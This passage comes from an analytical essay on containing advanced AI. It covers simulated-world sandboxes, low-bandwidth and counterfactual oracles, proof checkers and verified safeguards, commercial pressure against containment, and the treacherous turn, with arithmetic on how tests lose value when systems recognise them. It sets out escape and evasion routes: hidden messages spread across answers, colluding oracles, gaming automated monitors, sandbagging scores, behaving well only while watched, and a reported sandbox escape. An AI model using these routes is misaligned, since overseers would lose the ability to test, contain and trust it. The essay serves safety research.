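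Developers can run many tests without talking to the system. Tailcalled's example is *Factorio*, a game about building factories. A tester can measure how well a system plans by letting it play and counting the goods its factories produce. It is harder to test how a system treats people without conversation. A commenter called gjm objected that this is what we care about most, and that putting accurate models of people into the game would take enormous computing power and might be cruel to the simulated people.

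The bolder version contradicts itself, because keeping a system away from people is a form of containment. A list of boxing measures on the Alignment Forum includes limiting what passes between the system and people, and *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* describes restricting a system's means of influencing the world as "essentially what boxing means". Something also has to enforce the restriction. If a developer decides not to talk to a system but runs it on a machine that can send email, the system can still send messages to people.

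At most, the argument can establish that a box is enough if it lets nothing persuasive reach anybody. People have proposed several versions of such a box, which differ in how much they let out.

### No output, or only a score

In the most closed version, no information gets out, so the developers learn nothing. Forum critics pointed out that building such a system would waste the developers' time.

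A test therefore needs some output, and the least revealing kind is a number that a program prints after the run ends. In *The Singularity*, a reply to critics, Chalmers imagines superintelligent beings who leave millions of simulated universes running overnight and collect statistics at the end. He thinks they could probably keep the danger from these unobserved simulations low, and that the greatest danger of leakage comes from simulations that somebody watches.

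Showing testers only a final score gives the system very little opportunity to influence them. The score carries only a few bits, and the testers decide before the run what it will measure, so the system cannot add an explanation, a promise or a plea. The system may still be able to affect the score, for instance by doing badly on purpose, and the score may determine whether the developers release the system.

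### Watching a simulated world

Most proposals let people watch the system, because a score reveals little about how the system reached it. Chalmers's simulated world is one such proposal, and *The leakproof singularity* mentions the further condition that the systems inside must not be able to discern how their observers react. A manipulator normally tries something, sees how the victim responds and adjusts, so a system that never sees a response would have to get everything right without that feedback.

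*Anthropomorphic AI and Sandboxed Virtual Universes*, a 2010 forum post, proposes a stricter condition. People would put information into the simulated world only when they build it, and after that information could only come out. The systems would grow up there as a community and believe they are human, so they would not plan an escape because they would not know they were confined. Their operators could pause the world, rewind it and listen to the systems' thoughts.

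The same writer later called that post "prescient but flawed" and developed the idea at length in *LOVE in a simbox is all you need* (2022). A "simbox" (simulation sandbox) is a simulated world for testing AI designs. It might be a fantasy world in which magic replaces technology, so that testers can see whether the systems discover powerful tools and what they do with them. The systems live their whole lives inside and lack even the words for computation and simulation. The post argues that such ignorance would restrain even a very capable mind. In its example, someone with the talent of the mathematician John von Neumann who grew up in a village around 400 BCE would at best have become another Pythagoras or Plato, and more likely a farmer. For the riskiest systems, nothing would leave the simulation except perhaps a score.

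Critics doubted that the system would stay unaware of the box. Tailcalled claimed in 2015 that a hidden box would be perfect, since nobody can escape from a prison without knowing that it exists. Another commenter replied that a clever system could deduce that the box exists, just as people worked out that nuclear fusion powers the stars without ever seeing inside one.

Tailcalled offered a better defense, arguing that a system may suspect it is in a box and still know nothing about the people outside. Many humans have wondered whether they live in a simulation without learning what would persuade the simulators. A commenter called dxu suggested building the system in Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to a few fixed rules. An inhabitant might guess that somebody made the grid, but it could not learn human psychology from anything in it.

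The Game of Life also removes the speed advantage of Vinge's fast-thinking prisoner. If dxu's builders limit the box's computing power, a system that makes itself more complex will run more slowly from their point of view, which gives them more time to switch it off. The system will not notice, because its whole world slows down with it.

These designs protect the observers mainly by keeping the system ignorant of them, and much less by preventing it from talking to them. Chalmers argued that a superintelligence with access to human writing could model its observers' psychology and behave in ways that led them to release it, without addressing them. It might, for example, be conspicuously kind to its neighbors whenever it guessed that someone was watching. Even without human writing, it could learn something about its makers from the design of its world.

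Chalmers concluded that a truly leakproof system is impossible, or at least pointless, because a system is of no interest to people unless they can at least observe it, and observing it lets out information that affects them. He still recommended simulated worlds for the early stages of AI because they are safer than giving a system a body in our own world. In *The AI containment problem*, Yampolskiy calls long-term confinement unlikely and hopes only to give researchers a little more time.

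Developers can hardly keep knowledge of people away from the models they now want to test, because language models learn from huge quantities of human text. *LOVE in a simbox is all you need* concedes that a moderately superhuman system that had absorbed much of the internet and knew it was in a simulation could be hard to contain, and advises against trying. For full protection, developers would have to train a new system only on the simulated world. That might be a good way to study a design, but it would not test the model they already have.

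Information can also leak in through the experimenters' choices. Suppose they watch a hundred systems, keep the ten they like best, and build the next hundred from those. After enough rounds, the systems will tend to behave in ways that observers like, much as if they had studied the observers' reactions, even though none of them ever saw an observer. To prevent this, the experimenters would have to avoid using what they see to decide which systems to develop further, but they usually watch the systems in order to make that decision.

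### An observer who cannot release the system

Tailcalled later suggested dividing the work between an observer, who may see everything, and a gatekeeper, who receives only a low-detail report. This is a form of Byzantine Laser's proposal to separate conversation with the system from control of the keys, and it has the same weakness, which is that the system may win over the observer. A very short report reduces the damage, because an observer who can send only "pass", "fail" or "test again" cannot relay the system's arguments for release to the gatekeeper.

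A developer could also replace the observer with a program, which the system can't flatter or frighten. Yampolskiy's protocol similarly has unintelligent programs handle every interaction with the system and gives them no power to release it. One forum critic replied that a system can also game an unintelligent program by finding behavior that satisfies its rules but defeats their purpose. Programs are therefore better suited to checking a factory's output than to testing whether a system is honest.

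### Answers from a fixed list

An *oracle* is a contained system that only answers questions. It is less closed than a simulated world because it communicates with people, but its designers can restrict what it says. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* considers allowing only "yes", "no" and "undetermined", which would make manipulating anyone much slower. Each additional answer the oracle gives, or additional option it can choose from, leaves more room for a hidden message.

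| What the oracle may send | Bits, at most | Possible messages |
|---|---|---|
| One yes-or-no answer | 1 | 2 |
| One probability from 0.000 to 0.999 | about 10 | 1,000 |
| Twenty yes-or-no answers | 20 | 1,048,576 |
| Twenty answers of yes, no or undetermined | about 32 | about 3.5 billion |
| A page of 3,000 characters at 8 bits each | 24,000 | a number with 7,225 digits |

A page of sensible English carries far less information than the maximum, because readers can partly predict each letter from the ones before it. At roughly one bit per letter, a common estimate, the page would still carry about 3,000 bits, or 150 times as much as the twenty answers.

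An oracle that can send only a few bits cannot convey much detail. Twenty bits hold two and a half characters of text, which is too little for a computer program, a machine design or a speech tailored to one listener's fears. By contrast, the people who won the AI-box game as the AI had at least two hours of conversation.

Limiting the number of bits in an answer does not limit its consequences. In 1775, Paul Revere arranged for lanterns in a Boston church tower to show how British troops were setting out, one if by land and two if by sea. The signal carried one bit, and it mattered because the people watching had agreed beforehand what it would mean. An oracle's "yes" matters in the same way if its operators have already decided how they will act on it. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* acknowledges that an oracle restricted to short answers can still push human development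 in a direction it chooses.

The choice of question therefore matters as much as the length of the answer. In Yampolskiy's example of a "safe question", a scientist has two possible cures for cancer that seem equally promising, and each would take three years to develop and test. The scientist asks the oracle which to try first. If the oracle deliberately gives the wrong answer, the cure arrives three years late, as it would after an unlucky coin toss. Operators can check any question by supposing that an enemy will choose the answer. The question is safe to ask if they could accept the consequences of every possible answer. "Is this system safe to release?" fails this check, even though its answer is a single bit.

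Small answers also add up. An oracle that answers twenty yes-or-no questions a day sends 24,000 bits in 1,200 days, or a little over three years. Operators can make a long message harder to assemble by resetting the oracle after each run, so it cannot remember what it has already sent. The same forum critic warned that people who receive one helpful answer after another may gradually relax the rules. Resets do not address this risk, which exists even if the oracle hides nothing in its answers.

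*Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* proposes two ways to catch a lying oracle. One is to ask only questions that people could eventually answer themselves, and to check a random sample of the answers thoroughly. The operators must choose the sample after the oracle has answered, or it might work out which answers they will check. If they check 1,000 answers and find no errors, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.3% of all its answers are wrong. They could still miss a single well-chosen lie. If the oracle lied in one of 100,000 answers, a sample of 1,000 would have only a 1% chance of including it.

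The other method is to put the same question to several different oracles that cannot communicate. A lie will go unnoticed only if they all tell the same one. This works poorly when the operators also restrict the oracles to very short answers. A yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, so two oracles that both lie will always agree. With 1,024 possible answers, two lying oracles that choose independently and at random from the wrong ones have only a 1 in 1,023 chance of agreeing.

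### Oracles designed to have no use for escape

*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) makes deliberately pessimistic assumptions. The oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, it receives its highest possible reward if it gets out, and at least one of the things it could say would eventually lead someone to release it. Under these assumptions, an ordinary oracle will find that answer and give it. The paper offers two designs that would remain useful even then.

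The *low-bandwidth oracle* can choose only from a list of answers its designers believe are safe. If they can estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message, they can allow every message shorter than that. Suppose the list contains n companies, and the question is whose shares will do best next week. The oracle's reward is (n − r)/(n − 1), where r is the chosen company's actual rank. With eleven companies, naming the best earns 1, the sixth 0.5 and the last 0.

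The oracle must care only about the reward for its next answer. Otherwise it could spread a dangerous message over several answers that are harmless individually. Two oracles could also split such a message between them. Armstrong and O'Rourke imagine designers who trust messages of up to 5 bits but have a question with 1,024 possible answers, which takes 10 bits to answer. The designers could ask one oracle for the first half of the answer and another for the second half. This is safe if they can verify the first half and settle the first oracle's reward before they start the second oracle. If they have to read both halves before checking either, the oracles can each supply half of a message that gets them both released.

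An oracle's answer may also make itself true. If a famous oracle predicts that a company's share price will rise, investors may buy the shares, and the price will rise because of the prediction. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) calls this problem "performativity" and treats it as fundamental to oracles. Armstrong and O'Rourke think the worst questions for a low-bandwidth oracle are those where it can make an unlikely outcome likely by announcing it, because it is then choosing the outcome instead of predicting it.

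Their other design, the *counterfactual oracle*, avoids this by rewarding the oracle only when nobody reads its answer. It works as follows:

1. People ask a question that later events will settle, such as how much profit a company will make.
2. The oracle gives its answer without knowing whether anyone will see it.
3. Usually, the harness shuts the oracle down with a reward of zero, and only then do people read the answer.
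4. Occasionally, perhaps one time in a hundred, the harness hides the answer from everyone. An automatic program waits for the true figure and rewards the oracle for accuracy.

Armstrong and O'Rourke call the hidden case an *erasure*. Manipulation can't raise the oracle's reward in an erasure, because nobody reads the answer. It can't raise the reward in the ordinary case either, because the reward is set to zero before anyone reads the answer. The oracle therefore does best by giving the answer that would be most accurate if nobody read it.

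The reward is I × S(F, o), where I is 1 in an erasure and 0 otherwise, F is the true value, o is the oracle's answer and S is a *proper scoring rule*, a formula that gives the highest average score for stating the true expected value. One such rule is −(F − o)². If a company is equally likely to make a profit of 4 or 10, the oracle does best to answer 7, the expected profit. It is then wrong by 3 either way and loses 9 points. If it answered 10, it would lose either 36 points or none, for an average of 18.

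Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the design on a small neural network that had to predict the profits of 26 imaginary companies. When people saw a forecast, the company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the forecast. For example, a company that would have made 6 made 7.8 after the network forecast 6. With training, the network's error fell to zero when its forecasts were erased but not when they were published, because it was predicting what profits would be if nobody saw a forecast. An oracle rewarded for the accuracy of its published forecasts could have scored perfectly on the same company by forecasting 10.5, because that forecast would have raised the profit from 6 to 10.5.

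A counterfactual oracle predicts what would happen if nobody saw its prediction, which is what people want from a warning. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that someone who asks about future risks hopes people will act on the answers and make them false. The oracle might describe the flood that would occur if nobody strengthened a dam, and its readers could then strengthen it. The paper also presents a variant in which answers are erased only in the imagined world that the system uses for planning, so the operators never have to hide a real answer.

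The original design requires that the program checking the answers resist tampering and be able to measure the truth. For example, if the question is whether a medical treatment works, somebody has to give patients the treatment even when the answer is hidden. The design also requires that nobody ask a second oracle the same question after an erasure. Otherwise, the first oracle could anticipate this and predict a world in which people had read the second oracle's answer.

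The counterfactual oracle, like BoMAI, is safe only if it has the goal its designers intended. A system with some other goal could pursue it through the answers people read, and the shutdown would come too late to stop them from acting on those answers. A fixed list of answers restricts a system even if its goals are unknown, so it is better suited to testing an unfamiliar model. But both oracle designs, like all the other versions, assume that the box is otherwise perfect and that the system can affect the world only through what it tells people.

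### Leaving without anyone's help

That assumption is the argument's first premise, and tailcalled treated it as the easy part. But people break into and out of computer systems all the time without anyone's permission. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing with certain safeguards disabled left their isolated environment and reached another company's systems, without persuading anybody to let them out. According to OpenAI, they were trying to solve the test, so they apparently didn't need to want freedom in order to escape.

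One of the two main interpretations of the incident is that harnesses fail even when no operator is fooled, and will fail more often as models improve. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, asked what to expect from much more powerful models if developers cannot contain one at this level (quoted in Booth 2026, *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*). An OpenAI employee told Booth that the company tries to repair each weakness it finds, but that nobody can anticipate everything a creative AI might do. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, which lobbies for preparation for advanced AI, wants better containment but warned that even best practices may not be enough.

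The other interpretation is that this harness was poor and developers can build better ones. Heidy Khlaaf, the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, told Booth that software sandboxes are "notoriously insecure" and that this environment was not truly sealed off. Khlaaf used to audit the safety of high-risk systems such as those in nuclear plants, which often have no physical connection to the internet. Big technology companies, Khlaaf said, define safety very differently. OpenAI also seems to think it can do better. In August, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) set out steps to strengthen security, monitoring and alignment.

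Khlaaf's interpretation fits this incident better, because a harness with reduced safeguards and an incomplete seal is weak evidence about the best harness people could build. But OpenAI had not considered its environment weak. Fatimah (2026), in *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*, reports that the company described it as a "tightly controlled digital testing ground". A developer's confidence in its harness is evidently not good evidence that the harness will hold, just as a gatekeeper's confidence in resisting persuasion is not good evidence that they will resist it. Hobbhahn's question also remains open, since nobody has tested an excellent harness on a system far more capable than these models.

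The stronger version of the no-access argument is wrong on both interpretations. The models did not need a gullible operator, and the test needed better barriers.

Leaving people out of a test can weaken containment, because people who watch a system may notice when something goes wrong. The OpenAI employee told Booth that the company did not, by default, monitor the separate system on which it evaluated models. A developer could keep human observers but allow them only to stop the test, not to release the system or reply to it. A persuasive system might still convince them to let a dangerous run continue, so an automatic alarm should also be able to stop the run.

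## Whether a contained system can still be useful

Better barriers and an automatic alarm might get a developer safely through a week of tests. But a superintelligence's owners will eventually want to use what it produces, and many people who accept that a harness could contain it during tests doubt that containment would hold once its output is put to use.

### Safe and useless

Yudkowsky and Soares agree that people can stop an AI from affecting the world. In *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, they suggest burying the computers in a dozen meters of concrete and never letting anyone near them. But then the owners would get no cancer cure or new technology from the AI. To get those, they have to open a channel from the AI to the outside world, and asking it to invent a new technology opens a very wide one.

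Alice, the operator who carries out the system's plans in their example, is such a channel. If she asks for a machine that nobody knows how to build, she has to follow some steps of the plan blindly. If she understood the reason for every step, a human team could probably have designed the machine without a superintelligence. Reviewers would have the same trouble. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the review to inspecting a machine built by an advanced alien race with a strong reason to trick the inspectors. Alice ends up building whatever the system chose, so the system acts on the world through her.

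This can happen without anyone manipulating Alice. Even if she refuses every request to open the door and follows every rule, she still carries out the plans, because that is her job. Committees and waiting periods therefore help her less than they help a gatekeeper, since five people who cannot understand a plan are not much safer than one.

The argument assumes that the system's goals differ from Alice's and that its useful plans contain steps she cannot check. Yudkowsky and Soares allow that the first assumption could be false one day, if people learn to build a system that wants good outcomes, but then nobody would need the box. The second assumption is easier to dispute.

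Chalmers concluded that a leakproof system would be of no interest to anyone, and some defenders of test harnesses agree that permanent containment is pointless. In a 2010 forum discussion of Chalmers, one commenter assumed that developers would use test harnesses but wrote that they would not restrain the machines permanently, because people want machine intelligence to help them reach their goals.

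The two sides therefore agree that a useful system will not stay contained, but they disagree about what a test can achieve before it leaves containment. The commenter sees a harness as a stage in development, like any other test equipment. Yudkowsky and Soares worry about the system's goals, which time in a harness does not change.

### Answers that need no trust

How much Alice has to take on trust depends on what she asks for. In mathematics, people can check an answer they could never have found.

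A *proof checker* is a program that reads a proof written in a formal language and rejects it unless every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. For example, an informal proof that the square of an odd number is odd might start by writing the number as 2k + 1. Its square is 4k² + 4k + 1, which equals 2(2k² + 2k) + 1, so it is also twice a whole number plus one. A formal proof has to justify even the expansion of the square and the regrouping of the terms. The result doesn't depend on the author's reputation or motives, so a liar has no more chance of getting a false step accepted than an honest author who makes a mistake.

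*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) compares a proof to a needle in a haystack, which is hard to find but easy to recognize. The paper notes that a proof checker needs only a few hundred lines of human-written code. People can therefore understand the checker without understanding the proof.

Mathematicians relied on this repeatedly in 2026. In July, Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's model Fable 5 refuted the Jacobian conjecture, which dated from 1939, with a counterexample 216 characters long, according to The Next Web's *An AI just broke an 87-year-old maths problem*. The conjecture says that if a map made of polynomials passes a certain test at every point, other polynomials can always undo it. A mathematician can check a counterexample using only algebra, by confirming that it passes the test and sends two different points to the same place. The mathematician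 Kevin Buzzard told Fortune (2026) that the result had been checked in Lean, a widely used proof checker, before Buzzard woke up.

The proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is a much larger example. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes how dozens of Claude agents wrote a complete Lean proof of 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems in 11 days. Reading it at one line per second without sleeping would take five months. Nobody has to, because a reader needs to trust only the checker, the axioms and the statement of the theorem. The proof uses Lean's three standard axioms, and a separate program confirmed that the statement matches the one in Lean's main library. The statement is one line long, and according to Anthropic it is the only Lean that humans wrote for the project.

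Even these few trusted parts can fail. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) presents a tiny false proof that Lean marked as correct. Two parts of Lean disagreed about the result of one operation on text, which produced a contradiction, and any statement follows from a contradiction. The flaw was outside the kernel, the small core that checks proofs, and anyone who listed the proof's axioms would have seen a suspicious extra one. Lean's developers fully repaired the flaw within five days of hearing about it. A superintelligence that wanted people to believe a false theorem would look for flaws of this kind. Its operators could make such flaws harder to exploit by rejecting any proof that uses an unusual axiom and requiring several independently written checkers to agree.

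Someone could build a useful contained system on this principle. People would choose a theorem, the system would write a proof, and a checker inside the harness would report only whether the proof is valid. Nobody would read the proof, so a message hidden in it would reach no one. The system could still withhold a proof, so the operators should conclude nothing if it fails to produce a valid one. Dalrymple and colleagues propose a similar AI that interacts only with a theorem prover and adds to a library of formal facts, though they have in mind systems below human level.

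In this arrangement, Alice learns something that perhaps no human could have proved, without having to carry out a plan she can't understand. So the claim that a contained system must be either useless or unsafe is too strong. The models that produced the proofs of 2026 were not superintelligent, but a sound checker works the same way regardless of what wrote the proof.

Programs are also mathematical objects, so a contained system could write software together with a proof that it meets a specification, a precise statement of what it must do. Such software would be worth a great deal of money, but it has to leave the harness to be used, and the specification has to cover everything its users care about. Suppose the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list meets it. If the users add that the output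 must contain exactly the same items as the input, the program has to sort, but it could still take a century to finish, or leak the data through its timing, one of Lampson's covert channels. The checker would still accept it, because the specification doesn't cover running time or leaks.

### Drugs, machines and policies

No program can check a new drug in this way. As Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge, even a perfect model of physics would not show whether a molecule is toxic, because that also depends on facts about human cells that someone has to measure. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, an essay skeptical of their approach, illustrates how far researchers are from simulating a drug's effects on a human body. In 2022, researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of a single, deliberately simple cell. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, and a drug may take years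 to do harm.

People can prove some things about a machine's software, but not about the rest of the machine. Before the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, engineers obtained a guarantee that bugs would not make its onboard programs fail. The guarantee did not cover a defective transistor or the physics of the landing. The essay attributes about 20% of the risk in Mars missions to software, so such a proof does not address the other 80%.

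A policy may not even have an agreed specification, because people disagree about which outcomes they want and the results depend on how millions of others react. According to the essay, something as small as a chatbot's reply presents the same difficulty. Nobody can say in advance whom it will mislead, because the person who receives it might post it online or put it in a speech.

A reply posted with the essay objects that the essay attacks a stronger claim than Dalrymple and colleagues made. One of their examples is a DNA synthesizer that provably cannot make certain pathogens. That is much narrower than proving an arbitrary piece of DNA harmless, which they did not suggest. This is a fair defense of verified equipment, but it doesn't help Alice judge an invention that isn't on any list of known dangers.

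People can test an invention with clinical trials and prototypes without believing the designer's explanation, but these tests reveal only what happens in the cases tried. If a drug causes harm in the tenth year, a one-year trial will miss it. An honest designer might produce such a drug by accident, but a hostile designer could choose it because the trial would miss the harm. Trials therefore protect much less well against a hostile designer than against a careless one, whereas a sound proof checker protects equally well against both.

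### Research on verified safeguards

Dalrymple and colleagues describe a family of methods, called *guaranteed safe AI*, for bringing some of the certainty of proof to systems that act in the world. The approach has three parts. A *world model* describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* proves that, according to the model, the system meets the specification, or puts an upper limit on the probability that it will not.

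The guarantee is only as good as the model, and small chances of error add up over many steps, as they do over many runs of a harness. If the model has at most an ε chance of being wrong at each of n steps, a system proved safe for those steps will stay safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For a power-grid controller that makes one decision an hour, with an ε of one in 10,000, the guaranteed probability of staying safe for a year is only about 42%.

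The formula assumes that the bound on ε holds whatever the system does. A powerful planner makes the bound hard to justify because it searches for plans that look good in the model, some of which look good only because the model is wrong. Specifications have the same weakness. Dalrymple and colleagues cite Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

A speaker in *Formal Verification is Overrated* objects that the approach merely moves the problem, since somebody still has to show that the world model matches the world. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and a model at least makes them explicit. This helps because experts can debate assumptions that are written down. But they have to write the model first, and *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) says that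 sound models based on physical laws "remain challenging to construct".

Results for today's AI agents are mixed. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) reviews 38 studies on checking the plans of agents built on language models. When researchers translated plain-language requirements into formal ones, the results were usually well formed but often failed to capture the intended meaning. A proof based on a mistranslated requirement gives false assurance. Blocking individual unsafe actions also did not reliably result in agents finishing their tasks safely.

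*Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) avoids modeling the world by verifying the barrier around the model instead. The paper studies PocketFlow, a small program through which a language model acts, and its proof treats the model as a source of arbitrary requests. However clever the model is, it can read files only in one folder, use only listed tools and take only a limited number of steps. The proof does not cover flaws in the operating system or hardware, or whether what the model writes is true.

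The less the model is allowed to do, the stronger the guarantee. If the listed tools include a general command line, which can run almost any program, the proof guarantees very little. This is a version of the Alice dilemma, except that a developer can choose a point between the extremes. Moon and Varshney also found that a specification can easily fail. They had language models write the formal specifications, and in one experiment a safety condition was trivially true because it referred to a record that nothing ever filled in. The condition still passed all three of their automatic quality checks.

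The largest public attempt to put these ideas into practice, backed by £59 million from the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), has become less ambitious about containment. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) set out the original plan, in which advanced AI would act only through a "gatekeeper", another AI that keeps an agent within proven limits. By November 2025, every leading model of the past year had exceeded Dalrymple's expectations, according to ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), and the agency abandoned its plan to fund a dedicated machine-learning team.

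In a new program thesis in May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, and turns first to cybersecurity. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* lists eight cybersecurity projects that share £22 million, and says the agency has dropped a planned call for applications in the physical world. The new direction has a precedent in an earlier American military program, where verified software that included seL4 withstood sustained attacks by testers, even on a helicopter with people aboard. The British program, which is due to end in 2027, has moved toward output that people already know how to check. Ammann warns that as AI systems produce more of the proofs, trust will concentrate in the specifications and assumptions, which people will still have to audit.

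### Systems without long-range goals

Alice's other premise was that the system has goals of its own. Drexler, the early advocate of confinement, later argued that a superintelligence needs no goals beyond its current task. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) describes a collection of AI services, each performing a limited task. A translation service, for example, could be far better than any human translator without needing power or freedom. Alice could ask one service for designs and another to look for faults in them, then choose a design herself.

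Drexler's treatment of advice shows how the choice of training objective could remove a reason for manipulation. If developers train a system to bring about good results, it can do better by steering the person it advises toward the option it prefers. A system trained to predict each option's results gains nothing from the person's choice, because its task ends when it has described those results.

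*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a *Scientist AI* that developers would train to explain events rather than pursue goals. One part would generate theories that explain the available data, and another would use those theories to give probabilistic answers to questions. The system could help human researchers and assist in designing safer AI. It could also act as a guardrail for an ordinary agent by estimating the probability that a proposed action would cause harm and blocking the action if that probability is too high.

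If developers could build such systems, Alice would be in a much better position. She might still not understand every step of a plan, and it might contain a mistake, but nobody would have hidden the mistake from her on purpose. Trials and expert reviews are designed to catch honest mistakes.

The main objection is that systems designed without goals may acquire them anyway. Training might produce goals by accident. Bengio and colleagues try to prevent this partly by keeping the training objective independent of the system's effects on the world. Drexler says that the conditions for avoiding agent-like behavior need more study. Users might also add goals deliberately. Someone could ask a Scientist AI which action would most increase a company's profits, carry it out, report the result and ask again. A short program could automate this loop, and together the program and the AI would pursue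 profit much as an agent does. Drexler lists as one risk of the approach that AI services could help people build dangerous agents.

Like BoMAI and the counterfactual oracle, these are designs for new systems, so they offer little help to someone who already has a powerful model and wants to use it safely.

### What competition does to a contained system

Developers are mostly building systems that are not contained. Bengio and colleagues write that the leading companies increasingly aim to build general-purpose agents that can plan and act on their own. Yudkowsky and Soares call the idea that a laboratory would keep its AI in a box "rather quaint". They point out that developers connect their models to the internet and let them run code, and that Microsoft and Apple have promoted AI with access to people's email, photos and calendars.

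By 2026, connecting models to tools had become a standard part of AI software. Moon and Varshney name LangChain, OpenAI's Agents SDK, OpenClaw and Hermes Agent among the frameworks through which models act, and Anthropic publishes a common standard for connecting models to tools. These standards organize what a model can do but do not guarantee that it will be safe. Yudkowsky and Soares cite a 2024 paper that found 20 vulnerabilities in 11 frameworks for language models, 19 of which could let an attacker run code remotely.

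Containment can make an AI less commercially valuable, because an assistant that can read a customer's email and book a flight is worth more than one that can only describe how to do it. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if one company kept its AI too constrained to act, a more reckless competitor would control the future instead. ARIA, which is outside the industry, also saw this pressure. It had hoped that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available, but says this hope turned out to be wrong.

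Dalrymple's 2024 thesis includes a simple model of when rivals might agree to use superhuman AI only inside systems with quantitative safety guarantees until the danger from uncontrolled AI has passed. Their willingness depends on how long that would take and what share of unconstrained AI's value they would earn in the meantime. The thesis estimates that people in 2024 saw the prospects as 30 years and 3%, and at those values the rivals would rather race. At 13 years and 6%, the situation becomes a *stag hunt*, a game in which each player does best by cooperating if the others do, but should defect if it expects them to defect. Even then, cooperation depends on trust between competitors, and Ammann's later thesis suggests that they are unlikely to build that trust in time.

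Drexler is more optimistic. He argues that competition gives people little reason to hand strategic decisions to AI, and that human oversight makes the design process more valuable instead of merely slowing it down. That may be true of a company's strategy, but developers have still given models access to tools. Withholding that access had lost them more sales than any other part of containment.

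Competitive pressure makes permanent containment harder for developers to accept than testing. A developer that tests a model in a harness for two weeks loses two weeks of sales, while one that never lets the model out loses most of the product. If a government required two weeks of testing from every developer, none would fall behind the others by complying. A ban on connecting models to anything would also treat competitors equally, but it would take away much of what their customers pay for.

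## What a passed test shows

A compulsory two-week test protects people only if a pass is evidence that the system is safe. *Treacherous turns in the wild* (Muehlhauser, 2021) quotes a 2014 argument by Bostrom that it might not be. In his example, developers watch a superintelligence in a sealed environment and release it only if it behaves in a friendly, cooperative way. A system that shares their goals will behave this way, but so will one with very different goals if it understands that it can achieve more after release than if the developers scrap it. The second system will keep behaving well until people can no longer stop it. Bostrom calls the change that follows a *treacherous turn*.

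The argument applies even to a harness that never leaks. In the 2010 forum thread where Tyler compared harnesses to prisons, a commenter called this argument much stronger than the one that an AI would suddenly escape, because the system will "try its best to pass all tests". Another participant had considered this a kind of escape, but agreed that it was a separate point of failure.

Even a highly intelligent system would make a treacherous turn only if it wanted something it could not get until after the test and realized that its behavior during the test affected its release. An agent like BoMAI, which cares only about rewards within the current episode, would have no reason to wait.

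But a much simpler process can have a similar result. Muehlhauser recounts an experiment from about 2001 in which the computer scientist Charles Ofria studied digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves and mutate. To stop them from evolving to copy themselves faster, Ofria had the software measure each mutant's speed in an isolated test environment and delete any mutant that was faster than its parent. Speeds held steady for a while and then began to rise again, because the organisms had evolved to recognize the test and stop copying themselves while they were in it. This required no planning or understanding, because the test deleted the fast organisms that showed their speed and left the ones that did not. A developer who keeps retraining a model until it passes a test could accidentally select for the same behavior.

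### How much a pass lowers the risk

The value of a pass depends on how often an unsafe system would also pass. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 new systems, 100 are unsafe. If safe systems pass 99% of the time and unsafe ones pass 20% of the time, 891 safe systems and 20 unsafe ones pass. About 2% of the systems that pass are therefore unsafe, compared with 10% of the whole group.

Now suppose that every unsafe system recognizes the test and behaves well, so that it also passes 99% of the time. Then 99 unsafe systems pass along with the 891 safe ones, and the risk after a pass is 99/990, or 10%. This is the same risk the developer started with, so the two-week test provided no information.

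In intermediate cases, a fraction r of unsafe systems recognize the test and pass as often as safe ones (99% of the time), while the rest pass 20% of the time. The overall pass rate for unsafe systems is then q = 0.99r + 0.2(1 − r). If the risk before the test is 10%, Bayes' theorem gives a risk after a pass of 0.1q / (0.1q + 0.9 × 0.99).

| Unsafe systems that recognize the test | Risk after a pass | Risk after a fail |
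|---|---|---|
| None | 2.2% | 90% |
| Half | 6.3% | 82% |
| Nine in ten | 9.3% | 50% |
| All | 10% | 10% |

A failed test is still alarming long after a passed one has become almost worthless as evidence. A commenter in another 2010 thread made the same point without the arithmetic, writing that a test might show that a system has the wrong values but could not show that it has the right ones.

Repeating the test helps less than a developer might expect. If no unsafe system recognizes the test and the results are independent, a second pass lowers the risk from 2.2% to 0.45%. If half of the unsafe systems recognize it every time, a second pass lowers the risk only from 6.3% to 5.5%, and no number of further passes can bring it below about 5.3%, because repetition screens out only the unsafe systems that don't recognize the test.

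The philosopher John Danaher compares Bostrom's reasoning to skeptical theism, the view that people who can see no good reason for some suffering cannot conclude that God has none. In Bostrom's case, people who see no sign of danger cannot conclude that there is none. The comparison suggests an objection, since an argument that discounts all favorable evidence in advance could make anything look dangerous. The objection works against someone who assumes that every unsafe system would pass, but not against the calculation, because researchers can investigate r, at least in existing models.

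### How well models recognize tests

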